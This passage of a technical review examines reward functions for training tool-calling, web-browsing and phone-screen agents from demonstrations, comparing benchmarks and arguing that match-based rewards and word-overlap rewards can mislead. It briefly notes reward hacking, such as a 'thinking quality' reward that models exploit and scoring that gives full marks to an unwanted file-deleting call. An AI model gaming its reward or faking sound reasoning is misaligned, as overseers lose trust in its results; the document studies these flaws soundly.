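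*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making each kind of credit depend on the previous one. A correct tool name earns 0.4. The right set of argument names adds 0.3, but only if the tool is right. Correct values add another 0.3, but only if the tool and argument names are both right. The concert call now gets 0 and the reworded weather call gets 0.7.

On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.19% with this reward and 65.33% with ToolRL's. Both versions also used their reward to estimate the difficulty of training problems and select suitable ones, so a better reward improved the selection too. Without the selection, the scores were 66.67% and 64.32%, and this gap of about 2.3 points is the fairer estimate of what the dependent scoring adds by itself.

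A call to the right tool with a wrong date gets 0.7, the same as the harmless rewording. Extra calls aren't penalized, so an agent that makes the expert's call and then an unwanted one, such as one that deletes a file, still gets full marks.

*STAR* does penalise extra calls, because it divides the total similarity by a count that grows with each one. Argument values that are numbers or true-or-false must match exactly, while text gets partial credit from ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. A call that omits an optional argument can get 0.5 where a strict pass-or-fail comparison gives 0, and "a4" counts as equal to "A4".

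The researchers compared rewards by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model in four ways, each after the same initial distillation from a larger model. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, the model scored 51.7% with STAR's reward, 51.1% with a pass-or-fail reward and 48.6% with ToolRL's. The differences were much larger on ACEBench, which requires a call format that wasn't in the training data. STAR's reward, which gives partial credit for fields, raised the model's score there from 39.0% to 53.0%, and ToolRL's raised it to 40.5%. The pass-or-fail reward, which requires a strict match, lowered it to 35.7%.

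The fourth reward was a variant of SWiRL, in which a model judges each step. *STAR* reports a case where it rewarded a useless action. The agent had already looked up San Francisco's airport, but when the user asked for its code and number of runways, the agent looked it up again instead of answering. The call was well formed and suited the question, so it scored 1.0, the maximum. STAR's reward gave it 0 because the reference was a plain answer with no call. Comparison with a demonstration caught the mistake in this case, but that depended on the demonstration being good. If the reference had repeated the lookup, the same call would have earned full marks.

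STAR is also still vulnerable to the algebra problem on plain answers, because it scores them with ROUGE-L. The reference here is "The ICAO code for SFO is KSFO, and it has 4 runways." An answer that changes only the 4 to a 5 matches eleven of the twelve words and scores 0.92, while the right answer "KSFO, 4 runways" scores 0.40. STAR has the same weakness with text arguments. In the weather example, it scores a call with the right city but the wrong date `2026-05-02` above the harmless rewording, whereas the reward that Liu and colleagues use scores the two equally.

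### Refusing to reinforce the best wrong action

*RMSWeb* applies the idea of separate fields to browsing, with four reward levels. An exact match gets 1.0, and an action that is right in its essentials, such as scrolling in the right direction by a different amount, gets 0.7. The right type of action with a wrong key detail gets 0.3, and a different type of action gets 0. The table shows how this and the other rewards score the two rollouts from the browser example, treating each action as a tool call with one argument and leaving out any separate format reward.

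| Reward | `click(19)`, wrong | `press(Enter)`, right |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Text overlap, zeroed below 0.5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Qian and colleagues | 1 | −3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.7 | 0 |
| *STAR* | 0 | 0 |
| *RMSWeb*, levels only | 0.3 | 0 |

None of these rewards scores the right action higher. Exact match and STAR give both actions the same score, so a group with only these two actions teaches the model nothing. *ActionOPD* would usually tie them as well, because it gives 0 to any valid action that matches none of its three teacher responses, however close it is. The other rewards still score the wrong action higher. Because the size of the gap cancels out, RMSWeb's 0.3 would push the agent towards the wrong click as strongly as text overlap's 0.89.

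When every attempt in a group is wrong, the least bad one still scores above average, so GRPO reinforces it even if the ranking is perfect. RMSWeb therefore adds a second check and learns from a group's ranking only if at least one rollout scores 0.55 or more, which under these levels means at least one action is essentially right. It also requires a standard deviation of at least 0.10. One rollout out of eight with a different score is enough to meet this, since the smallest such difference gives a standard deviation of about 0.106. In the browser example, the best score is 0.3, so the method rejects the group.

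Training still uses many of the rejected groups. For up to 64 of them per update, it directly raises the probability of the expert's action, as SFT does, but only on the action's tokens and not on the reasoning before them. This teaches the model the action when it had given it a low probability, and changes little when the probability was already high.

The researchers trained on about 4,500 difficult decisions, chosen where a successful attempt and a failed or slower one diverged. At first, the 8-billion-parameter model gave its wrong actions a higher average log-probability than the correct ones. About 31% of the groups failed the competence check at the start of training and about 21% at the end. These shares would presumably be lower on ordinary browsing steps, but the best available attempt can be wrong this often on the decisions that matter most.

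The scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model on three sets of live-website tasks. Each score is the average of three evaluations in which a language model judged success.

| Training | WebVoyager (%) | Online-Mind2Web (%) | WebTailBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 82.7 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| Four-level reward, no competence check or direct teaching | 84.9 | 62.7 | 54.7 |
| With the check, no direct teaching | 84.7 | 60.6 | 56.7 |
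| With both | 86.4 | 66.4 | 57.7 |

The full method beats SFT on all three benchmarks, and a 32-billion-parameter model also gained 1.2, 2.0 and 7.7 points. But the competence check alone made almost no difference on average. Scores rose on WebTailBench, fell on Online-Mind2Web and stayed about the same on WebVoyager. The improvement appeared when training also taught the model the expert's action on rejected groups. Rejecting a misleading signal prevents harm, but the model still needs something to learn from on the decisions it gets wrong. All of these reinforcement learning runs used the four-level reward, so they don't show how much that reward adds over text overlap.

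Some wrong actions can still pass the check. *RMSWeb* gives a web address 0.7 if its site and path match the expert's, even if the query string differs. Many travel sites put the date in the query string, so an address for the wrong day could count as competent. Text typed into the right box also gets 0.7 if it is similar enough to the expert's, and SequenceMatcher's similarity ratio for "1000" and "100" is 0.86. The published rules are only illustrative, and the full code may treat such cases separately.

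The correct action that the expert didn't take still scores lowest when another rollout matches the expert. If the browser group gains a fifth rollout that clicks 18, the group passes the check. RMSWeb's formula, which uses the sample standard deviation, then gives the expert's action +1.68, each wrong click −0.22 and `press(Enter)` −1.03. The agent now learns the expert's click, but training discourages `press(Enter)`, which is equally good, almost five times as strongly as each wrong click.

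## What if several actions are right but only one was demonstrated?

In the browser example, even a matcher that always recognises the expert's click would score `press(Enter)` as a miss, because the demonstration contains only the click. Wei and colleagues raise a similar concern about SWE-RL, whose reward for resemblance may discourage other patches that work equally well.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in agents that operate screens. The agent sees a screenshot of a phone or web page and responds with an action, such as tapping a point, typing text or swiping. In 2025, UI-R1 and GUI-R1 trained such agents with GRPO on single recorded steps. Their rewards combine scores for matching the recorded action's type, text and coordinates.

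Later systems usually count a tap as a match if it lands inside the bounding box, the rectangle around the element the expert tapped. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for matching the expert's type of action and another for matching its details. If the expert tapped, a tap on the wrong button scores 1, while a correct action of another type scores 0. Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them keeps the wrong tap from scoring higher, but both actions then score 0.

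### What a match and a mismatch show

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call the underlying problem partial verifiability. Let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of all actions that validly advance the task from state $s$, and let $\tilde a(s)$ be the demonstrated action. The reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \tilde a(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

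The reward is partially verifiable if a reward of 1 (a match with the demonstration) implies that $a$ is in $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$, the set of right actions, but a reward of 0 (a mismatch) does not imply that $a$ is outside it.

A match guarantees that an action is right only if the demonstrations are correct and the matcher is strict. In AndroidControl, a widely used collection of recorded phone tasks, Yang and colleagues found errors in the action types or coordinates of roughly 20% of the steps. To clean their training data, they ran an existing model ten times on each step and dropped the step if fewer than three runs chose the recorded action. This probably also removed some steps with several good options, because a capable model would often choose an option other than the recorded one.

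Their matcher is also looser than the definition. It accepts typed text if the word-level F1 score, a measure of word overlap, is above 0.5. If the expert typed "flights to Paris" and the agent types "flights to London", two of the three words match, so F1 is 0.67 and the agent gets full marks for the text.

### A higher match rate with worse actions

Yang and colleagues give an example with one decision and three possible actions: the demonstrated one, a valid alternative and an invalid one. The table uses the actions from the browser example and shows the probability each of two policies assigns to them.

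| Policy | `click(18)`, demonstrated | `press(Enter)`, valid | `click(19)`, invalid | Match rate | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Someone who saw only the match rate would choose the second policy, which matches the expert twice as often but fails half the time.

The example compares two fixed policies and doesn't show that training would turn the first into the second. Suppose ten rollouts from the first policy contain two demonstrated clicks, seven presses of Enter and one wrong click. With a reward for exact matches, each demonstrated click gets an advantage of +2.0 and every other rollout gets −0.5. Enter gets the same penalty as the wrong click, but seven times as often.

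In a toy policy with one adjustable score per action, a gradient step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 33.6% for the demonstrated action, 55.6% for Enter and 10.7% for the wrong click. The wrong click becomes slightly more likely because it picks up some of the probability that Enter loses. The match rate rises from 20% to 33.6%, but true success falls from 90% to 89.3%. Further steps reverse this dip because the policy ends up choosing the demonstrated action, which is valid, almost every time.

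When the model can learn to copy the expert's choice in a single decision, the main drawback is that it loses the alternatives. The reward is more of a problem when the expert's choice is unpredictable. If half the experts click the button and half press Enter, and nothing on the screen indicates which to expect, even a flawless agent can match the expert only about half the time. Training then rewards and penalises correct actions more or less at random.

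### From single steps to whole tasks

Yang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how often an agent completes its task:

$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \eta).$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $J$ is online success, the probability that the policy completes the task when it acts in a live environment.
- $H$ is the maximum number of steps.
- $M$ is the match rate, the average probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action in states from the expert's data.
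- $\eta$ is the average probability, in the same states, that it gives to valid actions other than the demonstrated one.
- $C$ measures the mismatch between the states the policy reaches and those in the expert's data. For each state and step, divide the probability that the policy is in that state at that step by the state's share of the expert data. $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

The proof assumes that every failed attempt includes at least one invalid action, so the probability of failure is at most the sum, over all $H$ steps, of the probability of an invalid action at each. In the expert's states, the probability of an invalid action is $1 - M - \eta$ on average. The policy may visit different states, but no state is more than $C$ times as common at any step as in the expert's data, so the probability of an invalid action is at most $C(1 - M - \eta)$ per step. Summing over the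 $H$ steps shows that the probability of failure is at most $HC(1 - M - \eta)$.

The guarantee can be very weak. Even in the best case, $C = 1$, if an agent has a 90% chance of a valid action at each step of a ten-step task, the lower limit is $1 - 10 \times 0.1 = 0$, which guarantees nothing. If errors at different steps were independent, this agent would make no errors in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, the limit rises to 0.9, close to the 90.4% expected with independent errors.

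Even $C = 1$ is unrealistic for a task with several steps. Yang and colleagues include the agent's history in the state, so a state from the third step can't recur at the seventh. If each of ten steps supplies a tenth of the expert's data, states from the third step make up 10% of the data but all the states the agent sees at that step. This gives $C = 10$ even for an agent that copies the expert perfectly. With $C = 10$, the limit is above zero only if more than 99% of the agent's actions are valid.

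The theorem also requires that the policy never reach a state missing from the expert's data. But a valid action that nobody demonstrated will often lead to such a state, and the theorem then gives no limit. It is therefore of little use for predicting an agent's success rate. It is useful for identifying two things that the match rate leaves out: how far the agent strays from the recorded states, and how often it chooses a valid action that nobody demonstrated.

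### Leaving the expert's path

Like SFT, stepwise training on recordings suffers from exposure bias. Every step starts from a recorded state, so the agent never has to continue from the results of its own actions.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how the resulting errors compound in imitation learning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a mistake at each step in the expert's states. If the agent can always recover at once, it makes about $H\varepsilon$ mistakes in a task of $H$ steps. In the worst case, though, one mistake ruins every later step as well. A mistake at the first step then costs $H$ steps, one at the second costs $H-1$, and so on, for an expected cost of about

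$$\varepsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

For a 20-step task with a 1% error rate, this is 2.1 bad steps instead of 0.2. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same two growth rates, $H\varepsilon$ and $H^2\varepsilon$, for screen agents that imitate recordings. It adds that real interfaces keep changing after recording, which moves the agent further from the states it was trained on.

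A well-known remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published in 2011. The agent acts for itself, an expert says what they would have done in each state it reached, and the agent trains on these answers together with the original data. This teaches the agent how to continue after its own mistakes. However, DAgger needs an expert who can answer new questions, so a fixed collection of recordings isn't enough.

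Partial verifiability widens the gap. If the agent takes a valid alternative at the third step, it gets no credit for that choice, and the recording usually has no example of what to do on the next screen.

### Offline scores and live tasks

Researchers often evaluate screen agents offline, by comparing their actions with recorded ones, because live tests are slow and need working apps. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, ran both kinds of test on popular Chinese phone apps. An agent passed a task offline only if every action matched the recording. In the live tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged from the whole session whether the agent had completed the task.

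All three agents tested both offline and online scored higher online. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an existing agent, scored 29.3% offline and 38.9% online. Scores for the two sizes of UItron, the researchers' own agent, rose from 40.5% to 44.4% and from 47.4% to 54.1%.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to recovery. A live agent can go back after a wrong step, but offline a single mismatch fails the task. Accepting valid alternative actions would also raise live scores above offline ones, and these totals can't separate the two explanations. The tests also used different sets of tasks. The offline set had 109, and the online set kept only the 86 that the agents could complete in the live environment. UItron's online scores come from a version with additional reinforcement learning, while its offline scores come from the version before it, so the comparison for UI-TARS is cleaner.

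*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison because it applies both standards to the same 2,689 phone tasks. Its agent, which checks the result of each action and can go back, reached the goal page in 54.11% of tasks but matched the whole demonstrated path in only 33.51%, so at least 38% of its successes differed from the demonstration. A model trained only with SFT, without the mechanism for going back, had a similar gap (44.81% against 27.48%), so recovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the success measure is lenient. It requires only that the agent reach the final page, so an agent that ordered the wrong size of coffee could still pass.

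Changing the history in the prompt can make offline tests more realistic. In an ordinary offline test, the agent sees the expert's earlier actions. Qu and colleagues replaced these with the agent's own actions and reasoning wherever its action had matched the expert's. The average match rate rose for all eight models tested, by 0.05 to 3.66 percentage points. Across six models, the new score correlated more strongly than the ordinary one with live success on AndroidWorld, a test in which agents operate real Android apps. The method still returns the agent to the expert's path after every mismatch, so it doesn't measure how well the agent recovers or whether its alternative would have worked.

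This limitation also affects the same researchers' training results. With training sets of 16 to more than 8,000 recorded tasks, reinforcement learning with the two-point reward outperformed SFT on the same data, especially in apps that the data didn't cover. But the researchers measured this advantage by how often the agents matched the recorded actions. The agents became better at predicting what experts do in new apps, which may not raise their success rate on live tasks by the same amount.

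### Limiting how far the policy drifts

Yang and colleagues' main remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In state $s$, the divergence of the policy $\pi$ from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

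The reference is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The training objective subtracts a penalty, a small multiple of the policy's divergence from this reference, so moving away from the reference improves the objective only if the reward rises by more than the penalty. Many recent systems, including the one Qu and colleagues trained, omit the penalty because it requires keeping a second model in memory.

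In theory, the penalty limits both quantities that the match rate leaves out. Suppose the divergence is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state (here $\varepsilon$ is no longer an error rate). Then

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}{\rho} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \eta \le \delta + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any state in the expert's data, and $\delta$ is a limit on the average probability that the reference policy gives to actions other than the demonstrated one. The first limit holds because a policy that behaves almost like the reference at each step can drift only a little further from it with every step. The second holds because a policy close to the reference can't move much probability away from the demonstrated action.

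These limits are also too loose to guarantee much in practice. With 40,000 distinct states in the data, $\rho$ is at most 1/40,000. For ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first limit lets $C$ grow by about 57,000. The second limit is useful only if the reference policy already chooses the demonstrated action most of the time. After SFT, Yang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model did so in fewer than half of the Android test steps. The second limit also applies to valid alternatives, so it makes the match rate more informative by stopping the agent from using them rather than by giving it credit when it does.

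The case for the penalty therefore depends on experiments. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. "Action-aware SFT" is the researchers' variant of SFT, which gives more weight to action tokens and includes some examples without reasoning. The first two score columns are match rates on recorded web and Android steps, and the last is the share of live AndroidWorld tasks completed.

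| Training | Web match (%) | Android match (%) | AndroidWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 28.5 | 45.7 | 5.2 |
| Action-aware SFT | 32.0 | 44.5 | 13.0 |
| Then RL without a KL penalty | 43.8 | 49.8 | 21.7 |
| Then RL, KL coefficient 0.001 | 42.7 | 55.8 | 25.2 |
| Then RL, KL coefficient 0.01 | 43.4 | 51.5 | 21.7 |
| Then RL, KL coefficient 0.05 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 20.0 |

The two SFT rows show that a match rate can be a poor guide to live performance. With action-aware SFT, the Android match rate fell slightly, but the number of completed tasks rose from 6 to 15 out of 115.

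The model completed 29 tasks with the best KL coefficient and 25 without a KL penalty. That difference is small, although Yang and colleagues found a gap of the same size when they left out action-aware SFT. Too strong a penalty removed the benefit, presumably because it stopped the model from learning much.

The training curves support the researchers' explanation. The reward rose almost identically with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, however, the policy's entropy dropped sharply, meaning it concentrated on fewer options, and performance on both the recorded Android steps and the live tasks got worse as training went on. The match rate on the training data therefore stopped being a good guide even to matches on new recordings. Partial verifiability alone wouldn't explain that, and ordinary overfitting to the training steps probably contributed.

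Yang and colleagues then compared offline and live scores across checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

| Checkpoints | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| With a KL penalty | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Without a KL penalty | 0.63 | 0.53 |

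The offline score predicted live success better when training included the penalty. But the published p-values imply only about 14 checkpoints in each group, so the difference between 0.89 and 0.63 could be due to chance. Checkpoints from the same training run also resemble each other, which weakens the evidence further.

A separate experiment tested a simpler task, finding a named element on the screen. This takes one step, and usually only one element is correct, so the match rate nearly equals the success rate. Performance rose and then levelled off, without the declines seen in longer tasks. Even without a KL penalty, scores on two such tests had a Pearson correlation of about 0.98. These results fit the idea that the problems come from long tasks and multiple valid actions, although both tests were offline.

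### Reducing the penalty for a mismatch

If a mismatch is weak evidence of an error, training can also give it less weight. Yang and colleagues leave positive advantages unchanged and multiply negative ones by

$$\lambda = \min(\lambda_0 + \kappa\,\hat p,\ 1),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the group that matched the demonstrated action, and $\lambda_0$ and $\kappa$ are constants chosen for each model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they set $\lambda_0 = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1.5$. If one of eight rollouts matches, $\lambda$ is about 0.69 and the advantage of each mismatch changes from −0.38 to −0.26. With three or more matches, the full penalty applies.

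The reasoning is that once the policy mostly agrees with the expert, its remaining mismatches are more likely to be real errors. But a low match rate can occur because the model prefers a valid alternative or because it is bad at the step, and the formula reduces the penalty equally in both cases. In the browser example, Enter and the wrong click would still get equal negative advantages.

On the 4-billion-parameter model, this change raised AndroidWorld success from 39.1% to 42.6%, or from 45 tasks to 49. On WebArena-Lite-v2, which has 154 tasks on locally hosted websites, it raised the average over four evaluations from 22.2% to 24.4%. Both gains are only about four tasks, and Yang and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to its settings.

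The chosen settings nearly disable the method for two of the four models. The 3-billion-parameter model used $\lambda_0 = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, which reduces the penalty by less than 4% when one of eight rollouts matches and leaves it unchanged when more do. The 7-billion-parameter model used $\lambda_0 = 1.4$ and $\kappa = -0.5$, which reduces the penalty only when seven of the eight match, again by less than 4%. This second setting contradicts the stated reasoning, because a single mismatch among eight rollouts should be the most likely to be wrong.

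Yang and colleagues also tried multiplying all negative advantages by the same constant when training the 3-billion-parameter model. Its AndroidWorld score was 19.1% with a constant of 0.75 and 20.0% with 0.9, compared with 25.2% for the adaptive rule. However, the scores listed for the adaptive rule are identical to those of the KL run in the earlier table, and that run should not have used the rule. The 25.2% may therefore come from ordinary training, in which case reducing every penalty lowered the score.

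### Gains on live tasks

The complete method, which combines data cleaning, action-aware SFT and reinforcement learning, improved all four models on both live tests. The 3B and 7B models were built on an older generation of Qwen than the other two.

| Model | AndroidWorld before (%) | After (%) | WebArena-Lite-v2 before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.5 | 25.2 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| 7B | 7.8 | 29.6 | 4.9 | 22.6 |
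| 4B | 27.0 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 24.4 |
| 8B | 30.4 | 42.6 | 15.3 | 26.6 |

Rewarding matches with a single demonstrated action can produce agents that complete more tasks. Training used only recorded steps, and on AndroidWorld, SFT raised the number of tasks the 3-billion-parameter model completed from 4 to 15, while reinforcement learning raised it to 29. The KL penalty and the reduced penalties each made a difference of four tasks, so most of the 14-task gain from reinforcement learning came from the basic matching reward.

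Some of the improvement may come from learning when to stop. Yang and colleagues counted an AndroidWorld task as complete only if the phone ended in the right state and the agent declared that it had finished. An untrained model that did the work but never issued the final command would have failed, and a model can learn that command directly from the demonstrations. Experts also have little room to differ on this step, so rewarding a match with the demonstrated action works well there.

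## Does a reward for expert-like steps teach sound reasoning?

Reasoning is sound when its steps follow from the problem and from each other and support the conclusion. An agent usually writes some reasoning, takes an action and eventually reaches a result, and a reward can score any of these. A reward for matching the expert's click scores the action, and a reward for passing a project's tests scores the result. Neither score depends on the written reasoning, so a model can earn more reward without reasoning more soundly.

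### Leaving the reasoning unscored

Deng and colleagues left SRL's monologue unscored to let the model reason in its own way. This makes sense for a small model, which may need to write out reasoning that a stronger one skips. It also works with demonstrations that record only the expert's actions, such as developers' patches. The model earns no reward for padding its reasoning with the expert's favourite phrases.

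An action can match the expert's even when the reasoning behind it is bad. Suppose the expert's next line simplifies 16/64 to 1/4. One rollout divides both numbers by 16. Another crosses out the 6 in each number and is left with 1/4. Both write the expert's line exactly and score 1, and a check of the final answer would also pass both.

Training still changes the unscored reasoning, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, including those in the monologue. If the other rollouts in the group score lower, training reinforces crossing out digits as strongly as dividing. On 15/54 the same trick gives the wrong answer, 1/4, so over many problems it should lose more than it gains. Training on actions therefore favours reasoning that works on the training problems, but only through the actions it leads to.

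### Scoring the reasoning by its words

Some rewards do score the reasoning, for instance by the probability that a model gives to the expert's reasoning. A simpler reward counts the words that the model's reasoning shares with the expert's. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) compared this simpler reward with one based on a chain of medical facts from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug, the disease it treats and the symptom that the disease causes. The 24,660 multiple-choice training questions were generated from chains of one to three links, and each came with its chain and with reasoning written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3,675 test questions needed two to five links.

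The word-overlap reward is the Jaccard similarity of the two pieces of reasoning, multiplied by a repetition penalty:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{|T_{\text{model}} \cap T_{\text{target}}|}{|T_{\text{model}} \cup T_{\text{target}}|} \times \phi_{\text{rep}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{model}}$ and $T_{\text{target}}$ are the sets of distinct words in the model's reasoning and in the reference, so the fraction is the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Repeating words doesn't change the fraction, because a set contains each word only once, but the factor $\phi_{\text{rep}}$ lowers the score of repetitive text.

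Sets also have no order, so "the infection caused the fever" and "the fever caused the infection" have a Jaccard similarity of 1. Ordinary words can outweigh the medical ones. Suppose the reference has 200 distinct words, ten of which name the key facts. An attempt with 200 distinct words that shares 100 with the reference, including all ten, scores 100/300, or 0.33. Another attempt of the same length that shares 110 words but none of the ten scores 110/290, or 0.38. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that cutting out the middle of a piece of reasoning had little effect on the answer. Much of the text that an overlap score compares may therefore hardly matter.

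The alternative is a path reward, which counts only words that name things on the question's chain. If $c$ is the share of those words that the model's reasoning contains, the reward is $1.2c$, plus 0.3 if the reasoning contains at least two of them, again with a repetition penalty. Extra words don't lower the reward, so the model can reason in its own style. But the reward still measures word overlap, just with a shorter list. It doesn't measure how the model connects the facts, so a list of the right names can score as well as an argument.

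Kansal and Jha first trained an 8-billion-parameter model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Every run included a reward for the right answer. Before this training, the model scored 65.0%.

| Training questions | Right answer only (%) | With word overlap (%) | With path reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69.4 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| 10,000 | 67.6 | 65.7 | 64.2 |
| 24,660 | 70.2 | 65.8 | 68.4 |

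Adding either reward for the reasoning made the results worse. Word overlap did worse than the path reward only on the largest training set. One likely reason for the harm is that the researchers sampled only two rollouts per question. GRPO then gives the higher-scoring one +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are. A model that is right 65% of the time will produce two right or two wrong answers to at least 55% of questions, if its attempts are independent. Those pairs tie and change nothing when only the right answer is rewarded, but once a reasoning score is added, small differences in vocabulary determine which rollout training reinforces.

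The picture changed when the researchers first used SFT on 19,660 of the questions and kept 5,000 for reinforcement learning.

| Reward after SFT | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9 |
| Right answer only | 79.5 |
| Right answer only, with a larger penalty for wrong ones | 79.5 |
| Path only | 79.3 |
| Path and right answer | 68.0 |
| Path and right answer, with the larger penalty | 82.2 |
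| Path, right answer, word overlap and "thinking quality" | 55.2 |

Kansal and Jha conclude that word overlap teaches a model to mimic the expert's style, while the path reward teaches it to combine facts. The claim about word overlap is plausible given the formula, but their experiments are weak evidence for it. After SFT, they tested word overlap only in the mixture that fell to 55.2%. That mixture also included a "thinking quality" reward, which gave points for numbered lists and words like "therefore", and which they found prone to reward hacking.

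The path reward's best result is 2.7 points above the comparable run without it, or about 98 more questions answered correctly, which is too large a difference to be explained by the choice of test questions. But combining the path reward with a plain reward for right answers did much worse than using either alone, so the outcome depends heavily on how the two are balanced. Rewarding right answers alone accounts for 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained over SFT.

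All these figures measure final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Kansal and Jha print several sample responses as successes, including one from a larger model trained with the path reward. It picks the right option on a question about a 17-year-old patient, but its reasoning wrongly describes her as "not yet of childbearing age".

### What models learn from corrupted reasoning

Researchers can also test what expert reasoning teaches by damaging it before training. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long maths solutions from a reasoning model, then repeated the training on altered copies. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks.

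| Training solutions | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the base model, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

The results show that a model which already knows some arithmetic can learn from solutions full of arithmetic errors. The paper's subtitle, which says that structure matters and content doesn't, is too strong, because randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability. Presumably the model learned to write random digits in its answers too. It was also sensitive to shuffling the steps. Their order is part of the reasoning, since a shuffled solution uses results before deriving them and so is unsound as an argument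 even if every line is true.

The model could still copy the surface features of an argument without its substance. After training on shuffled steps, it began over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", even though it had not yet written anything to reconsider.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and removed any connection between the reasoning and the problem. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. The reasoning was a log of the cells that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined before it found a path. A program can replay such a log and check every entry. In the swapped version of the data, each maze kept its correct path but came with another maze's log.

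On mazes without loops, a model trained on paths alone solved 10.0%, one trained with correct logs solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped logs solved 83.3%. When models were trained and tested on cave-like mazes, the one trained with correct logs solved 56.2% and the one trained with swapped logs solved 89.1%. A second training run gave 64.9% and 86.8%. The models trained with swapped logs never wrote a valid log.

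Written reasoning may help because of its content, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to answer. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) describes these competing explanations and reports evidence for content. The maze results, where an irrelevant log helped, seem instead to support the computation explanation, or at least the idea that a consistent format helps.

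The maze result doesn't carry over well to other settings. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter language model on 50,000 mazes. On one unfamiliar kind of maze, it solved 99.3% after training on correct logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 78.2% with no logs. In this experiment, swapped logs gave no benefit over having none, and correct logs usually did best, although the researchers call these results largely consistent with their others.

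A follow-up with two of the same authors also limits the claim. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems whose reasoning a program can check. The training problems had up to 15 operations, and the test problems had up to 23. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

| Reasoning in the training data | Up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 (%) | 20 (%) | 23 (%) |
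|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Opening scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Irrelevant reasoning was worse than none in this case, and only models trained on mostly intact reasoning could solve longer problems. The high average in the third row comes from short problems. So the content of the reasoning matters most on problems harder than those in the training data.

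The model in the second row learned to write a scrambled opening, so none of its reasoning passed the validity check, yet its answers were as good as those of the model trained on valid reasoning. On long problems with 23 operations, even the model trained on valid reasoning made mistakes, and 31.6% of its right answers followed invalid reasoning. About half of those cases contained no arithmetic or formatting error, and the program found the fault only by comparing the reasoning with the problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantities.

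### Higher scores after similarity training

These experiments show that accuracy can rise while the reasoning is invalid, so SRL's higher scores aren't evidence of sounder reasoning unless someone also examines the reasoning. The experiments didn't use similarity rewards, however, so they don't show that SRL's gains came from form alone.

Deng and colleagues report that their model learned to mix planning and verification into its solutions. That is encouraging, but Li and colleagues' model also wrote the phrases that people associate with checking one's work. The verification would be evidence of sound reasoning only if it found real mistakes.

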